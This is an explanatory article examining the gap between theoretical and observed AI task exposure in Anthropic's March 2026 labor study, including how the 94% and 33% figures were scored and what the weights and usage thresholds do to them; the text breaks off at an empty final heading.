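# The gap between theoretical and actual AI task coverage in Anthropic's March 2026 labor study

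## What the study compared and what it found

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, could speed up far more work than people now use them for. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Claude's developer, Anthropic, measured this difference by occupation in *Labor market impacts of AI*, which the company published on March 5, 2026. They found that a language model could in theory speed up 94% of the work in computer and mathematics occupations (the group's theoretical exposure), while people's work use of Claude covered 33% (its observed exposure). The difference of 61 percentage points is the group's coverage gap.

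Massenkoff and McCrory wanted an early warning of job losses from AI; they did not set out to study the gap. COVID-19 pushed unemployment up within weeks, and the cause was obvious without refined statistics. Trade with China in the early 2000s worked more slowly, and Massenkoff told Axios, in *Anthropic launches AI job destruction detector* (2026), that economists still debate what it did to employment. If AI works as slowly, its effects could go unnoticed for years among those of tariffs and ordinary recessions. So the two economists decided in advance which occupations they expected AI to hit hardest, then compared unemployment in those occupations with unemployment elsewhere. So far, they have found no systematic rise in unemployment in the occupations they singled out.

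Ranking occupations this way requires a measure of each one's vulnerability, and earlier measures have a poor record. Massenkoff and McCrory cite a prominent attempt to count the jobs that firms could move abroad. It classed about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable, but a decade later most of those jobs had seen healthy employment growth. To avoid relying only on what could happen to a job, they combined a list of tasks that language models could do with a record of tasks that people have Claude do. The coverage gap is the difference between the two.

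### Occupations as bundles of tasks

Economists who study technology and work usually treat an occupation as a set of tasks, because a machine seldom takes over a whole job at once. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), a paper on how measures of exposure are built, traces this approach to research on how computers replaced people in routine tasks and made them more useful in non-routine ones. Massenkoff and McCrory use teaching as an example. AI can grade homework but cannot manage a classroom, so a teacher's job is less exposed to AI than a job that can be done entirely from home.

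The standard list of US work tasks is the Occupational Information Network, or O\*NET, a free public database that the Department of Labor sponsors. It has detailed data on 923 occupations and more than 19,000 task statements, most of them a single sentence. For instance, one task of a computer systems engineer is to "monitor system operation to detect potential problems."

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) point out in *GPTs are GPTs* that O\*NET puts a casino cashier cashing checks and an online merchant e-mailing to confirm an order under the same broad activity, carrying out sales or other financial transactions. A measure built on broad activities would treat the two tasks alike, even though the merchant needs only a computer and the cashier has to be there in person.

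O\*NET gives everyone in an occupation the same list of tasks, whatever a particular programmer or nurse does all day. The list may also leave out skills that nobody thinks to write down. Eloundou and colleagues concede that it is unclear how far occupations can be broken down into tasks, and that their analysis largely fails if the breakdown misrepresents most work. Massenkoff and McCrory face the same risk, since they measure both theoretical and actual use against the same task list.

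Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* describes "exposure" as the potential for AI to interact with a job, and warns policymakers that exposure scores are conjecture rather than measurement. High exposure can mean that AI will replace a worker, that it will help the worker, or only that it could do either.

Massenkoff and McCrory combine three sources. The list of tasks comes from O\*NET. The estimates of theoretical coverage come from Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania, who rated tasks by whether a language model, alone or with added software, could at least halve the time a person needs. The data on actual use come from the Anthropic Economic Index, a recurring release in which Anthropic sorts samples of Claude use by O\*NET task and tracks whether people delegate a task to Claude or collaborate with it.

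Suppose workers in an invented occupation spend 40% of their time writing code, 30% answering customers' questions, 20% writing reports and 10% installing equipment. If the raters judge that a language model alone would halve the time for everything except the installing, theoretical exposure is 90%. Suppose also that Claude's records show plenty of work use for the code but almost none for the questions and the reports, and that all the coding use is automated, meaning that people hand the task over and take back the result. Observed exposure is then 40%, and the coverage gap is 50 points. If people instead worked through the code with Claude, which the study calls augmentative use, the code would count for half and observed exposure would drop to 20%.

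A "share of tasks" in this study is a share of working time, so a task that fills half the week counts for more than one that comes up twice a year. O\*NET does not list hours, so Massenkoff and McCrory had Claude estimate how long workers spend on each task, as *Who Counts as Exposed?* notes. For broad occupational groups, they then averaged the results for individual occupations, giving more weight to those with more workers.

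### The headline figures and the chart

The study's best-known figures are for computer and mathematics occupations, where theoretical coverage is 94% and observed coverage is 33%. Office and administrative work has nearly as much theoretical coverage, at 90%, but the text of the study gives no observed figure for it. This is one reason the computer figures have come to represent the whole result. Claude's users are most concentrated in computer and mathematics occupations, however, and the ratio of observed to theoretical coverage may differ in other groups.

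At the other end, 30% of workers, including cooks, motorcycle mechanics, lifeguards, bartenders and dishwashers, have an observed exposure of zero. An occupation scores zero when its tasks appear too rarely in the samples of Claude use to meet a minimum, so it can score zero even if some of its workers use Claude. The 30% is a share of workers, although Axios reported it as roughly 30% of occupations. The two shares can differ because some occupations employ millions of people and others a few thousand.

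Most people saw these results in a radar chart, which places 22 occupational groups on spokes around a circle. A point farther from the center means a larger share of work. The points for theoretical exposure form a large blue shape, and those for observed exposure form a small red one inside it. The blue shape extends far out for management, business and finance, computing, law and office work. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new study shows AI is nowhere near its theoretical job disruption* describes a significant distance between the two shapes in nearly every group. The area outside the blue shape represents work that the raters judged to be beyond language models, such as pruning trees, operating farm machinery and representing clients in court.

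Walker (2026), in *Most Radar Charts Should Just Be Bar Charts*, complained that the radar format hides comparisons that bars would make obvious, and redrew the data as bars. A stronger reason to prefer bars is that the eye compares areas, and area on a radar chart grows with the square of the distance from the center. If red stood at 35% of the blue distance on every spoke, which is roughly the proportion for computer work, the red shape would fill only about 12% of the blue one. The gap is large, but the chart would make red look about a third as large relative to blue as it is.

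### Three misreadings

The 33% is a share of all the work in computer and mathematics occupations, but many readers have taken it for a share of the 94%. The Decoder reported that language models could speed up 94% of the group's tasks and that Claude covered "only 33 percent of those tasks." Angelo (2026), in *Anthropic just mapped out which jobs AI could potentially replace*, an article for Fortune, used almost the same words. The study's wording encourages this misreading because it introduces observed exposure with the question of which tasks that models could speed up are seeing automated use. However, the calculation averages over every task in the occupation, feasible or not, and Anthropic states the result as "33% of all tasks."

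Computer and mathematics occupations have a theoretical exposure of 94% and an observed exposure of 33%, so people use Claude for about 35% of the work it could help with (33 divided by 94). This share is only two points higher than observed exposure because almost all the work in the group is feasible. The difference would be much larger in a group with a theoretical exposure of 20% and an observed exposure of 7%. People there would also be using Claude for 35% of what it could help with, even though their observed exposure is far below 33%.

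The 33% figure is also probably much higher than the share of work that AI does in these occupations. Once Claude's work traffic for a task passes the minimum, all the time that workers spend on that task counts as covered. In the invented occupation above, writing code adds its full 40 points whether one in ten workers or nine in ten hand their coding to Claude. The figure is too low as a measure of the work in which Claude plays any part, because augmentative use counts for only half. It also leaves out everything that people do with ChatGPT, Gemini or other companies' models.

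The 94% refers to work that a model could speed up, with a person still doing it. Eloundou and colleagues counted a task as exposed if a model could at least halve the time a person needs to complete it at equal quality, and they deliberately did not distinguish between helping workers and displacing them. Angelo loosely described this as models being "theoretically capable of handling 94% of their tasks." Anthropic's caption is just as imprecise, describing the blue area as the share of tasks that language models "could theoretically perform."

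The looser wording is partly justified. When Eloundou and colleagues checked their ratings, they found that halving the time corresponded closely to whether the model, or software built on it, could do the core of a task or nearly all of it. But someone still has to set up the request, check the result and answer for it, as the rating assumes. If a model exactly halved the time for every task in that 94%, the same workers would still need 53% of their present hours for the same work. That would be an enormous change in how people write software, but it is far from a model doing 94% of the job by itself.

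### Red growing to cover blue

Massenkoff and McCrory expect the gap to close. They write that as models improve, adoption spreads and deployment deepens, "the red area" (actual coverage) "will grow to cover the blue" (theoretical coverage). They plan to repeat the measurement as new data arrive and to treat a narrowing gap as an early sign of economic change.

Massenkoff and McCrory give no date for the forecast, and neither do their sources. Eloundou and colleagues expressly declined to predict how fast anyone would adopt the technology. The two areas also use data from different years. The blue area is based on ratings of what language models could do in early 2023, which Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge could use an update. The red area is based on Claude use in August and November 2025. If raters assessed the same tasks again with current models in mind, the blue area might grow too,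 and the gap could widen in some occupations even as use rose.

Closing the gap depends on how much people use AI as well as on how capable it is. In *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, a model of the US economy in 2030 that Anthropic released later in 2026, users enter separate expectations for AI's capability and for how extensively people will use it. The March study measured use only once, in late 2025, so it leaves open whether coverage of computer work will rise from 33% to somewhere near 94% in two years or in twenty. People who do that work would have to retrain quickly in the first case, but could adapt over the length of a career in the second.

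## How theoretical exposure was scored

The blue area in the chart comes from ratings that Eloundou and colleagues collected in early 2023. They wrote a rubric for deciding whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes. People and an early version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, applied the rubric to the work listed in O\*NET. No model attempted the tasks, so each score is a prediction of what a model could do.

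### The rubric

Raters were to imagine a worker of average skill with a laptop and the most powerful OpenAI language model. The model accepted and produced only text, could take in about 2,000 words of context, and had no information from the past year unless the worker supplied it. Work counted as equal in quality if the person receiving it would not notice or care that the worker had used the model.

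On these assumptions, each task received one of four labels:

- E0: a model would not halve the time, or the task needs hands or a lot of human contact.
- E1: the model alone, in a chat window, would halve the time.
- E2: the model alone would not be enough, but software built on top of it would be.
- E3: the task also needs a system that can view or create images.

Eloundou and colleagues merged E3 into E2 in all their analyses, so E2 stands for both from here on.

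Raters could label a task E2 if they found it "easy to imagine additional software" that would halve the time, even if that software did not exist. The rubric's worked examples set a generous standard. Negotiating a contract is E2 because each side could write down its position and have a model resolve the dispute, although, according to the rubric, many people would first have to accept new tools. Prescribing antibiotics is also E2, though a human still has to make the final decision. One task of computer research scientists, applying "theoretical expertise and innovation" to create new technology, is E1 on the grounds that a model can learn the expertise in training. That was a bold prediction about a model from early 2023, and the task is among those that make up the 94%.

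### People and GPT-4 as raters

The human raters mostly labeled O\*NET's 2,087 "detailed work activities", which are broader than tasks, and Eloundou and colleagues applied those labels to the 19,265 tasks. The researchers labeled the plainly physical activities themselves. Contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI labeled the rest, along with some of the tasks. The contractors knew what language models could do, but they did not come from a wide range of occupations and mostly did not know which occupation an activity belonged to. GPT-4 rated every task with its occupation specified.

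People and GPT-4 agreed on 80.8% of tasks when judging whether a model alone would be enough. Both answered "no" for about 85% of tasks, so they would have agreed about 75% of the time if they had answered at random in those proportions. The correlation between their answers was only 0.22, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match.

People and GPT-4 broadly agreed on whether a task was feasible at all, with or without added software, but hardly agreed on whether a model could do it without help. On feasibility, they agreed 82.1% of the time, against about 50% by chance, and the correlation was 0.65. Some of this agreement arose because Eloundou and colleagues adjusted GPT-4's instructions until its answers came closer to a sample of human labels. A slightly different prompt also lowered GPT-4's average score for an occupation from 33% to 26%.

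Massenkoff and McCrory almost certainly used GPT-4's ratings rather than human ones. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), which compares seven measures of exposure, about 44% of tasks fell below Massenkoff and McCrory's cut-off for feasibility. That matches the share GPT-4 rated as infeasible, whereas people rated 53% that way. The ceiling in the chart is therefore based on the ratings that count more tasks as feasible.

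### Alpha, beta and zeta

Eloundou and colleagues added up the labels in three ways, which differ only in how much an E2 task counts. In the formulas below, E1 and E2 are the shares of tasks with those labels. The last two columns contain the averages across all tasks in O\*NET.

| Measure | Formula | People's ratings | GPT-4's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha (α) | E1 | 15% | 14% |
| Beta (β) | E1 + 0.5 × E2 | 31% | 35% |
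| Zeta (ζ) | E1 + E2 | 47% | 56% |

Alpha is the lower bound and assumes a model with no added software. Zeta is the upper bound and assumes that all the software the raters imagined exists. Beta is halfway between them. Eloundou and colleagues chose the half weight to allow for the extra investment such software needs, but did not estimate it from data.

In the invented occupation from the previous section, suppose a model alone can speed up the code and the reports (60% of working time together), but can speed up answering customers' questions (30%) only with software connected to customer records. Alpha is then 60%, beta 75% and zeta 90%. If observed exposure is 40%, the coverage gap for the same job and technology is 35 points measured from beta and 50 points measured from zeta.

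The choice of weight matters even more across the economy, because most of the potential the raters saw depended on added software. A model alone could speed up about 15% of tasks, and software raised this to between 47% and 56%. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, researchers at MIT recalculated how many US workers are in occupations with an exposure above one half. Using GPT-4's 2023 ratings, they counted 5.5 million workers if E2 tasks count for nothing, 36.2 million if they count half and 74.1 million if they count in full. They describe the weight as a normative choice that cannot be settled with data.

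### What the 94% counts

Massenkoff and McCrory label the blue area "β", which suggests that E2 tasks count half. The 94% for computer and mathematics occupations is hard to reach that way. If *a* is the share of the group's work that a model alone could speed up, and *s* is the share that needs software, then *a* + 0.5*s* = 0.94. Since the two shares cannot add up to more than 1, *a* has to be at least 0.88. Raters would have had to judge that a model from early 2023 could by itself halve the time for at least 88% of the work in computing and mathematics. By the same reasoning, the 90% for office and administrative work requires at least 80%.

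The published ratings make this very unlikely. In GPT-4's ratings, proofreaders had an alpha of 90.9%, and only four occupations scored higher. For this to be true, the average for all computer and mathematics work would have to be close to that figure. The human ratings fit even less well, since their highest beta for any occupation was 84.4%, for survey researchers.

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, directly calculated the average for computer and mathematics occupations. Scoring E2 tasks at one half, they got 74.1%, the highest of any group. They weighted tasks equally within each occupation and occupations equally within the group, whereas Massenkoff and McCrory weighted tasks by time and occupations by employment. Different weights could move the figure by some points, but workers would have to spend nearly all their time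 on tasks that a model can do alone to raise it from 74% to 94%.

The 94% is much easier to explain if every feasible task was counted in full. For occupations that usually require a bachelor's degree, as most computer jobs do, GPT-4's ratings average 17% on alpha, 51% on beta and 84% on zeta. A group average of 94% is high for zeta but plausible. The chart therefore most likely shows zeta labeled as beta. This is unproven because the study's main text does not state the weights, and a footnote only lists the choice between "{0, 0.5, 1} or something else" as a judgment call.

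Counting software-dependent tasks in full would also make the two areas easier to compare. Such a task counts in full toward the red area once people hand enough of it over to Claude. With half weights, an occupation made up entirely of these tasks could reach an observed exposure of 100% while its theoretical exposure, which is meant to be the upper limit, stayed at 50%.

Massenkoff and McCrory report that the ranking of occupations hardly changes when these judgment calls are made differently. That is reassuring for their study of unemployment, which depends on the ranking, but the size of the coverage gap depends on the scores themselves. If the 74.1% is roughly what half weights would give, the gap for computer work would be about 41 percentage points instead of 61. About a third of the 61-point gap would then come from counting software-dependent work in full.

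### What the 97% validation shows

Massenkoff and McCrory checked the 2023 ratings against how people had used Claude. Across four earlier releases of the Anthropic Economic Index, 97% of that use was for tasks rated as feasible. They take this as a sign that theoretical capability and actual use are highly correlated.

A high validation score means that the raters rated as feasible nearly all of what people now do with Claude. It doesn't show how many of the tasks they rated feasible are actually out of reach, and those errors would make the gap look too large. If the raters had rated every task in O\*NET feasible, including roofing and dishwashing, all of Claude's use would have fallen on feasible tasks and the score would have been 100%.

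The result still carries some information, because the raters did not call everything feasible. If people spread their use of Claude evenly over all tasks, 56% of it would fall on feasible ones. The breakdown by rating, which The Decoder also reported, is more revealing when set beside GPT-4's ratings of all tasks:

| Rating | Share of all tasks | Share of Claude use |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone (β = 1) | 14% | 68% |
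| Added software (β = 0.5) | 42% | 29% |
| Not feasible (β = 0) | 44% | 3% |

Tasks that a model can do alone get nearly five times as much use as they would if use were spread evenly across tasks. Software-dependent tasks get only about 70% of their even share, yet they make up three-quarters of the tasks rated feasible. The usage data therefore support the ratings most strongly for the smaller group of feasible tasks. The low use of software-dependent tasks is consistent with nobody having built the software, with people doing this work in products other than Claude, and with the raters having been too optimistic.

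Even the strong result for the model-alone tasks may be largely due to a few popular tasks, such as writing code. The MIT paper *Who Counts as Exposed?* tested whether the 2023 scores could be used to distinguish feasible tasks with a meaningful amount of Claude use from feasible tasks without it. Given one task of each kind, the scores correctly identified the one with meaningful use about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

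### The objection that the ceiling is conjecture

Critics object that the blue area records opinions about models, not tests of them. Equitable Growth's warning that exposure scores are conjecture applies to it. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a review of how researchers use the 2023 ratings, adds that the ratings become less informative when applied to times and places further from where they originated, though policy research still builds on them. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) proposes three standards for any score that guides policy: it should rest on outside evidence, others should be able to inspect the reasoning, and researchers should recheck it regularly. GPT-4's 2023 ratings meet none of these standards, because GPT-4 had no evidence about the tasks and did not have to give reasons that others could examine, and the exercise included no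 plan for repeating it.

Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged that the subjectivity of their labels was a fundamental limitation and that good labels would require people who do the jobs. They also guessed that real time savings would be somewhat or much smaller than they estimated, which is one reason they set the threshold as high as 50%.

*Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* shares the objection but also provides the best reply to it. Records of use cannot replace a theoretical ceiling, because they reflect one product's users and can severely understate what AI could do in industries that are slow to adopt it. No one has a set of correct answers to check the scores against, either. Any estimate of unused potential requires some judgment, because it concerns work that people are not yet doing with AI.

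This is a good defense of having a ceiling, but it does not show that the ceiling should be 94%. Comparisons with other measures suggest that the 2023 ratings are reliable for a coarse distinction and much less so for finer ones. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) scores tasks by how well AI could learn them through reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Its scores correlate with beta at about 0.91 across all work, but at only about 0.4 when physical tasks are excluded. Some disagreement is natural, since the two measures assess different things. Still, most of their agreement seems to come from rating physical tasks as beyond language models, and the coverage gap in computer work depends almost entirely on judgments about desk tasks.

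### Having models do the tasks

The most direct way to answer the objection is to give models the work and have experienced people judge the results. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee et al., 2026) did this for 6,648 of the O\*NET tasks on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model would save at least 10% of the time. The study collected 12,078 examples of these tasks, each with all the necessary information in the prompt. Five models from a pool of 41 attempted each example. People with relevant job experience then rated more than 60,000 responses from 1 to 9, according to how a manager would see them. A score of 7 or more meant that the manager could use the response without edits.

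Models reached that level 60% of the time. They matched the quality of an average worker in 49.7% of cases and exceeded it in 27%. In computer and mathematics occupations, where the theoretical ceiling is highest, the success rate was 55.6%, below the average for all work. Legal work had the lowest rate, 49.8%, and office and administrative work had 63.9%. The success rate in computing may have been low partly because the tasks were long. They would take a person about 20 hours on average, compared with about 3 hours in office work, and success in computing fell as tasks got longer.

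The 94% and the 55.6% measure different things, so the second can't replace the first. Eloundou and colleagues asked whether a person with a model could finish in half the time, and a response that needs some editing may well pass that test. Mertens and colleagues counted such a response as a failure. Their rate is also an average over 41 models, including small and old ones, so it understates what the best model could do. On the other hand, they tested only tasks that GPT-4 had already judged suitable, using a much lower bar of a 10% saving, and they gave the models information that a worker might need hours to gather. They also limited responses to 700 words and excluded work that involves opening files or repeated exchanges with colleagues, which is a large part of writing software.

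The experiment provides evidence on an error that the 97% validation cannot detect, which is rating a task feasible when models can't do it. Models produced usable responses to most of the tasks GPT-4 had judged suitable in every group except law, where the share was just under half, so the 2023 ratings had some basis. But four in ten responses to tasks judged suitable failed, so a rating of "feasible" is weak evidence that a model can do a task unaided.

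### The ceiling with the models of late 2026

The assumptions behind the ratings are out of date. The rubric classes reading more than 2,000 words, looking up recent facts and working with images as tasks that need additional software, but ordinary chatbots now do all three. Frank and colleagues note that general-purpose systems have moved from answering single requests to carrying out long tasks. The length of task that leading models complete half the time has doubled about every three months since 2024.

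Leading models have also improved quickly on workplace tasks. Mertens and colleagues found that the models' success rate on tasks that take about an hour and a half rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025, a gain of 8 to 10 points a year. At that pace, the success rate would be a little above 80% at the end of 2026. They expect rates of 88% to 97% on most of their tasks by 2030 if progress continues at the same pace, which they regard as a fast scenario.

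New ratings have not consistently raised estimates of theoretical exposure. *Who Counts as Exposed?*, a paper by MIT researchers, used seven openly available models to rate all 18,796 tasks in the current O\*NET. The models were told to assume a 2026 system that can browse the web and use office software through the worker's own accounts, but has no special connection to the employer's internal data. They also received news and research about AI, facts about the occupation, and an instruction to base the label on whichever part of the task takes the most time.

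Six of the seven models put more tasks in the model-alone category than GPT-4 had in 2023. GPT-4 had labeled 41.4% of tasks as dependent on hypothetical software, while the new models gave that label to between 12% and 24%. Even when software-dependent tasks count in full, the number of workers in occupations with exposure above one half drops from 74.1 million to 48.7 million.

This lower ceiling is no more reliable than the old one. The same seven models gave an average score of 31.1% with the extra material and the instruction about time, and 46.5% without them, compared with 34.8% in 2023. The wording of the exercise affected the result more than three years of progress in AI did. Among tasks for which people were already using Claude to a meaningful extent, 12.3% were rated unexposed under the stricter version, although someone can use a model for part of a task without halving the total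 time.

Estimates for the whole economy have changed little. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots or language models could do about 80% of work, measured by time, and that robots could do 34%. Language models could therefore do at least 46%, which is close to the lower end of the 2023 range. This agreement means little if the paper's estimate for language models is also based on the 2023 ratings, as the March study's is.

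For computer and mathematics work, a new rating could add at most six points to the 94%, but better models have made the existing figure more believable, because much of the software that raters had to imagine in 2023 now comes with the chatbot. The figure is still in doubt for work that depends on a company's own code, records and systems, because a model can speed up that work only where the company has given it access.

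## How actual use was scored

Massenkoff and McCrory scored each O\*NET task using records of Claude use from August and November 2025. Several of their scoring rules widen or narrow the coverage gap without any change in how people work.

### From a conversation to a task

If a programmer asks Claude why a billing program rounds some invoices wrongly and gets back a corrected version, that conversation can count toward the 33% only if Anthropic samples it. For the week of November 13 to 20, Anthropic randomly drew a million conversations from its chat application and a million records from its API, the interface through which a company's own software sends requests to the model (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026, *The Anthropic Economic Index report*). A chat record is a whole conversation, while an API record is a single request and its reply, sometimes from the middle of a longer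 session.

Claude then assigns each record to a task from a list of O\*NET tasks, based on the record's content. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* reports that the list has 17,659 tasks. The billing conversation would probably go under modifying software to correct errors, the most common task in both samples, which accounts for 6% of chats and about 10% of API records. A biologist's request for the same repair would count toward the same task, because Claude classifies the request, not the person's job.

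Some O\*NET tasks are so alike that a conversation fits several of them equally well. In those cases Massenkoff and McCrory split the count among the tasks.

Claude also labels the purpose of each chat. In November it classed 46% as work, 19% as coursework and 35% as personal. Only the work chats count toward observed exposure. API records seem to count whatever their purpose. *Who Counts as Exposed?* describes the total as work chats plus API traffic, although Claude classed only 74% of API records as work.

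The last label describes how the person used Claude, and it has five possible values. Two count as automation. In "directive" use, such as the billing repair, the person hands over a task and takes the result with little discussion. In "feedback loops", Claude does the task and the person reports back what went wrong. The other three count as augmentation: refining work together, asking for an explanation, and asking for comments on something the person has made.

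"Automation" here describes an exchange with a chatbot, not a change in how a company works. Appel and colleagues give the example of asking Claude to translate a paragraph into French, which counts as automated because it involves almost no back-and-forth, even though Claude has few decisions to make. A person who pastes the translation into a letter, checks it and sends it is still doing most of the job.

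### The formula

The task-scoring formula below is a reconstruction that follows *Who Counts as Exposed?* but uses simpler notation. According to *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (Yu, 2026), a study of AI exposure and working conditions, the appendix to the March study contains the same three elements: a usage threshold, a feasibility test and extra weight for automation.

A task scores zero if it has fewer than 100 observations of work use, or if the 2023 ratings class it as infeasible. Any other task scores

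½ + ½ × (*A* + *P*) / (*W* + *P*)

where *W* is the number of work chats for the task, *A* is the number of those chats that are automated, and *P* is the number of API records. All API records count as automated, on the grounds that a company which builds Claude into its software has usually integrated it more deeply into its work.

The fraction is the automated share of all use, so the score runs from 0.5, when every use is an augmentative chat, to 1, when every use is automated. Most tasks have a mixture of the two. For example, suppose a task has 300 work chats, 120 of them automated, and 100 API records, which all count as automated. Its automated share is 220 out of 400, or 55%, and its score is 0.775.

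Massenkoff and McCrory then average the task scores by working time within each occupation, and the occupations by employment within each group.

Under the feasibility test, a task that GPT-4 rated infeasible in 2023 scores zero even if thousands of people now do it with Claude. This probably makes little difference overall, because only 3% of Claude use falls on such tasks, but it means some of the blue area's mistakes also appear in the red area.

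### A worked example

Suppose that, for the tasks of the invented occupation in the first section, people now have Claude write the code for them, work through the customers' questions with it, and hardly ever use it for the reports.

| Task | Share of time | Feasible? | Use of Claude | Task score | Adds to observed exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 40% | Yes | Automated | 1 | 40 points |
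| Answering questions | 30% | Yes | Augmentative | 0.5 | 15 points |
| Writing reports | 20% | Yes | Below the threshold | 0 | 0 |
| Installing equipment | 10% | No | None | 0 | 0 |

Theoretical exposure is 90% if feasible tasks count in full, and observed exposure is 55%, so the coverage gap is 35 points. Of these, 20 come from the reports, which people could write with Claude but mostly don't. The other 15 come from the customers' questions, which workers already discuss with Claude. Those points would disappear if the workers simply took Claude's answers instead.

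### What the half weight does to the gap

Giving half weight to tasks that people do with AI's help makes sense for an early warning of job losses, because tasks they hand over entirely seem a better sign of such losses. But Massenkoff and McCrory list the relative weight of automation among their judgment calls, and did not estimate it from data.

The half weight for collaborative use makes less sense in a comparison with theoretical exposure. The 2023 ratings do not distinguish between the two kinds of use, so collaborative work counts in full toward the blue area but only half toward the red. The red area can therefore cover the blue completely only if collaborative use disappears. If everyone in computer and mathematics occupations used Claude for every feasible task, but always collaboratively, the chart would show theoretical exposure of 94% and observed exposure of 47%.

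Counting augmentative use in full could at most double observed exposure, from 33% to 66%, because every covered task already receives at least half credit. At least 28 points of the 61-point gap would remain.

The actual effect is probably much smaller. In the data that *Who Counts as Exposed?* matched to its own ratings, 7.6% of tasks score above zero and the average score over all tasks is 0.067, so the tasks above zero average about 0.88 (0.067 ÷ 0.076). If that also holds for computer work, full weights would raise the 33% to between 37% and 38%, and the half weight would explain only four or five points of the gap. The average for computer work could differ, since the 0.88 isn't weighted by how much time each task takes. Even so, most of the gap must come from tasks that score zero.

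The average is so high largely because of the API. The November sample contains about 460,000 work chats and a million API records, so API use outweighs chat use by roughly two to one if the economists pooled the samples as Anthropic drew them. Counting every API record as automated also inflates the scores. When Claude labeled the records one by one, it classed about three-quarters as automated. On that basis, a task that appears only in API traffic would score 0.88 instead of 1.

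Because of the weight, observed exposure can also fall while people use Claude just as much. Between August and November, the automated share of chats dropped from 49% to 45%. The score of a task that people do only through chat, with the average mix of uses, would have fallen from 0.745 to 0.725. Appel and colleagues suggest that new features, such as the ability to create files and remember earlier conversations, may have led people to collaborate with Claude more. If so, making Claude more useful reduced its measured coverage. They also used a newer model to label the November chats, which may account for some of the difference.

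### What the threshold does to the gap

The minimum of 100 observations is about 0.0025% of the traffic, which implies about four million records across August and November. Few tasks reach the minimum. More than 3,000 different tasks appeared in the November chats alone, but only 1,354 of the 17,992 tasks in the file Anthropic released score above zero. Even among tasks rated feasible, only about 14% score above zero.

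The minimum protects privacy and filters out tasks whose few records may be sorting errors. But it can also exclude rare tasks. A task that only a few thousand specialists do may never make up one record in 40,000, even if all of them use Claude for it every week. Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that some tasks closely resemble heavily used ones but are too rare for the samples to pick up.

When conversations fit two nearly identical tasks, the count is split between them, which can leave both tasks covered or neither. With 300 conversations, each task gets 150 and both count as covered. With 180, each gets 90, and both score zero if the economists split the counts before applying the minimum.

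The threshold has the opposite effect for common tasks, because they pass it so easily. Correcting errors in software accounted for about 60,000 chats and 100,000 API records in November, more than a thousand times the minimum. A task with exactly 100 observations and the same mixture of uses gets the same score. Because Anthropic samples conversations rather than users, those 100 observations could come from a few dozen enthusiasts in an occupation of half a million people. A task whose wording appears in several occupations also has a single score, so heavy use in one occupation makes the task count for the others. *Who Counts as Exposed?* found that only about 2% of tasks recur across occupations.

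For this reason Yu warns against reading the scores as the percentage of workers who use AI or the share of working time that AI has automated. Observed exposure is closer to the share of working time spent on tasks for which at least some people use Claude at work, with a deduction for collaborative use.

In the invented occupation, writing reports takes 20% of the time. The task adds nothing to observed exposure if it has 99 API records, but 20 points if it has 100. Averaging over many occupations smooths out these jumps, but they can greatly change the score of a single occupation with a few large tasks.

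The threshold also makes the measure insensitive to total use. Anthropic's November sample had a fixed size, so a task's count depended on its share of the traffic. If everyone had used Claude twice as much for everything, the expected counts and observed exposure would have been the same. In a fixed-size sample, a task can cross the threshold only if its use grows faster than the use of other tasks.

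A larger sample would push more tasks above a fixed minimum even if people's habits stayed the same. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) introduced a higher sampling rate and a new classifier, so unless the economists adjust the minimum, a rise above 33% in newer data could partly reflect the larger sample.

### From tasks to occupations

Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 74.5%, according to figures The Decoder took from the study. Customer service representatives follow at 70.1% and data entry keyers at 67.1%. Market research also exceeds 60%.

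Programmers score highly because they spend much of their time on the coding tasks that dominate Claude's traffic. Customer service representatives also score highly, because companies increasingly use Claude through the API for the main tasks of the job. API use counts as automated, so those tasks get nearly full weight.

The time weights make a large difference to the score for data entry keyers. In the January edition of the Economic Index, Appel and colleagues found Claude use for only two of the occupation's nine tasks. If all nine counted equally, observed exposure could not exceed 22%. But one of the two, reading source documents and entering the data, takes up most of the working day.

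Scores like this depend heavily on Claude's estimates of how long tasks take. For example, *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (2026) classifies only 37% of an actuary's tasks as highly exposed, but estimates that those tasks take up 89% of an actuary's time. The paper's time shares are somewhat more even across tasks than an earlier set from Anthropic, which Tamkin and McCrory obtained by asking a language model directly. If Claude's estimates for the March study are uneven in the same way as that earlier set, they give more weight to an occupation's largest tasks than the paper's shares would. More even shares would then lower the score of an occupation like data entry, where the largest task is the covered one, and raise the score of an occupation whose largest task is uncovered.

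Programmers score more than twice as high as computer and mathematics occupations as a whole because they are a small part of the group. US statistics count them separately from software developers, who are far more numerous, and the group also includes systems analysts, network administrators, support technicians and statisticians. If a group had 90,000 workers in occupations with an observed exposure of 30% and 10,000 in one with 75%, the group's figure would be 34.5%. Programmers make up an even smaller share of their actual group, so its 33% score mostly reflects other occupations. Much of the work in those occupations is planning systems, talking to users and keeping equipment running, which generates less Claude traffic than writing code does.

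The 33% average is therefore a poor guide to any particular computer job. For programmers, the coverage gap is at most about 25 points, because theoretical exposure cannot exceed 100%. Many others in the group must have observed exposure below 33% to produce that average.

The robustness check mentioned in the previous section also varied the definition of significant use, the handling of rare tasks and the extra weight for automation, and the ranking of occupations hardly changed. But the ranking can stay the same even if every score changes. If a different rule halved every occupation's score, programmers would drop from 74.5% to about 37% and the coverage gap would grow in every group. Occupations with a score of zero also help to keep the ranking stable, because they stay at the bottom whatever the weight for automation.

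### Counting whether Claude succeeded

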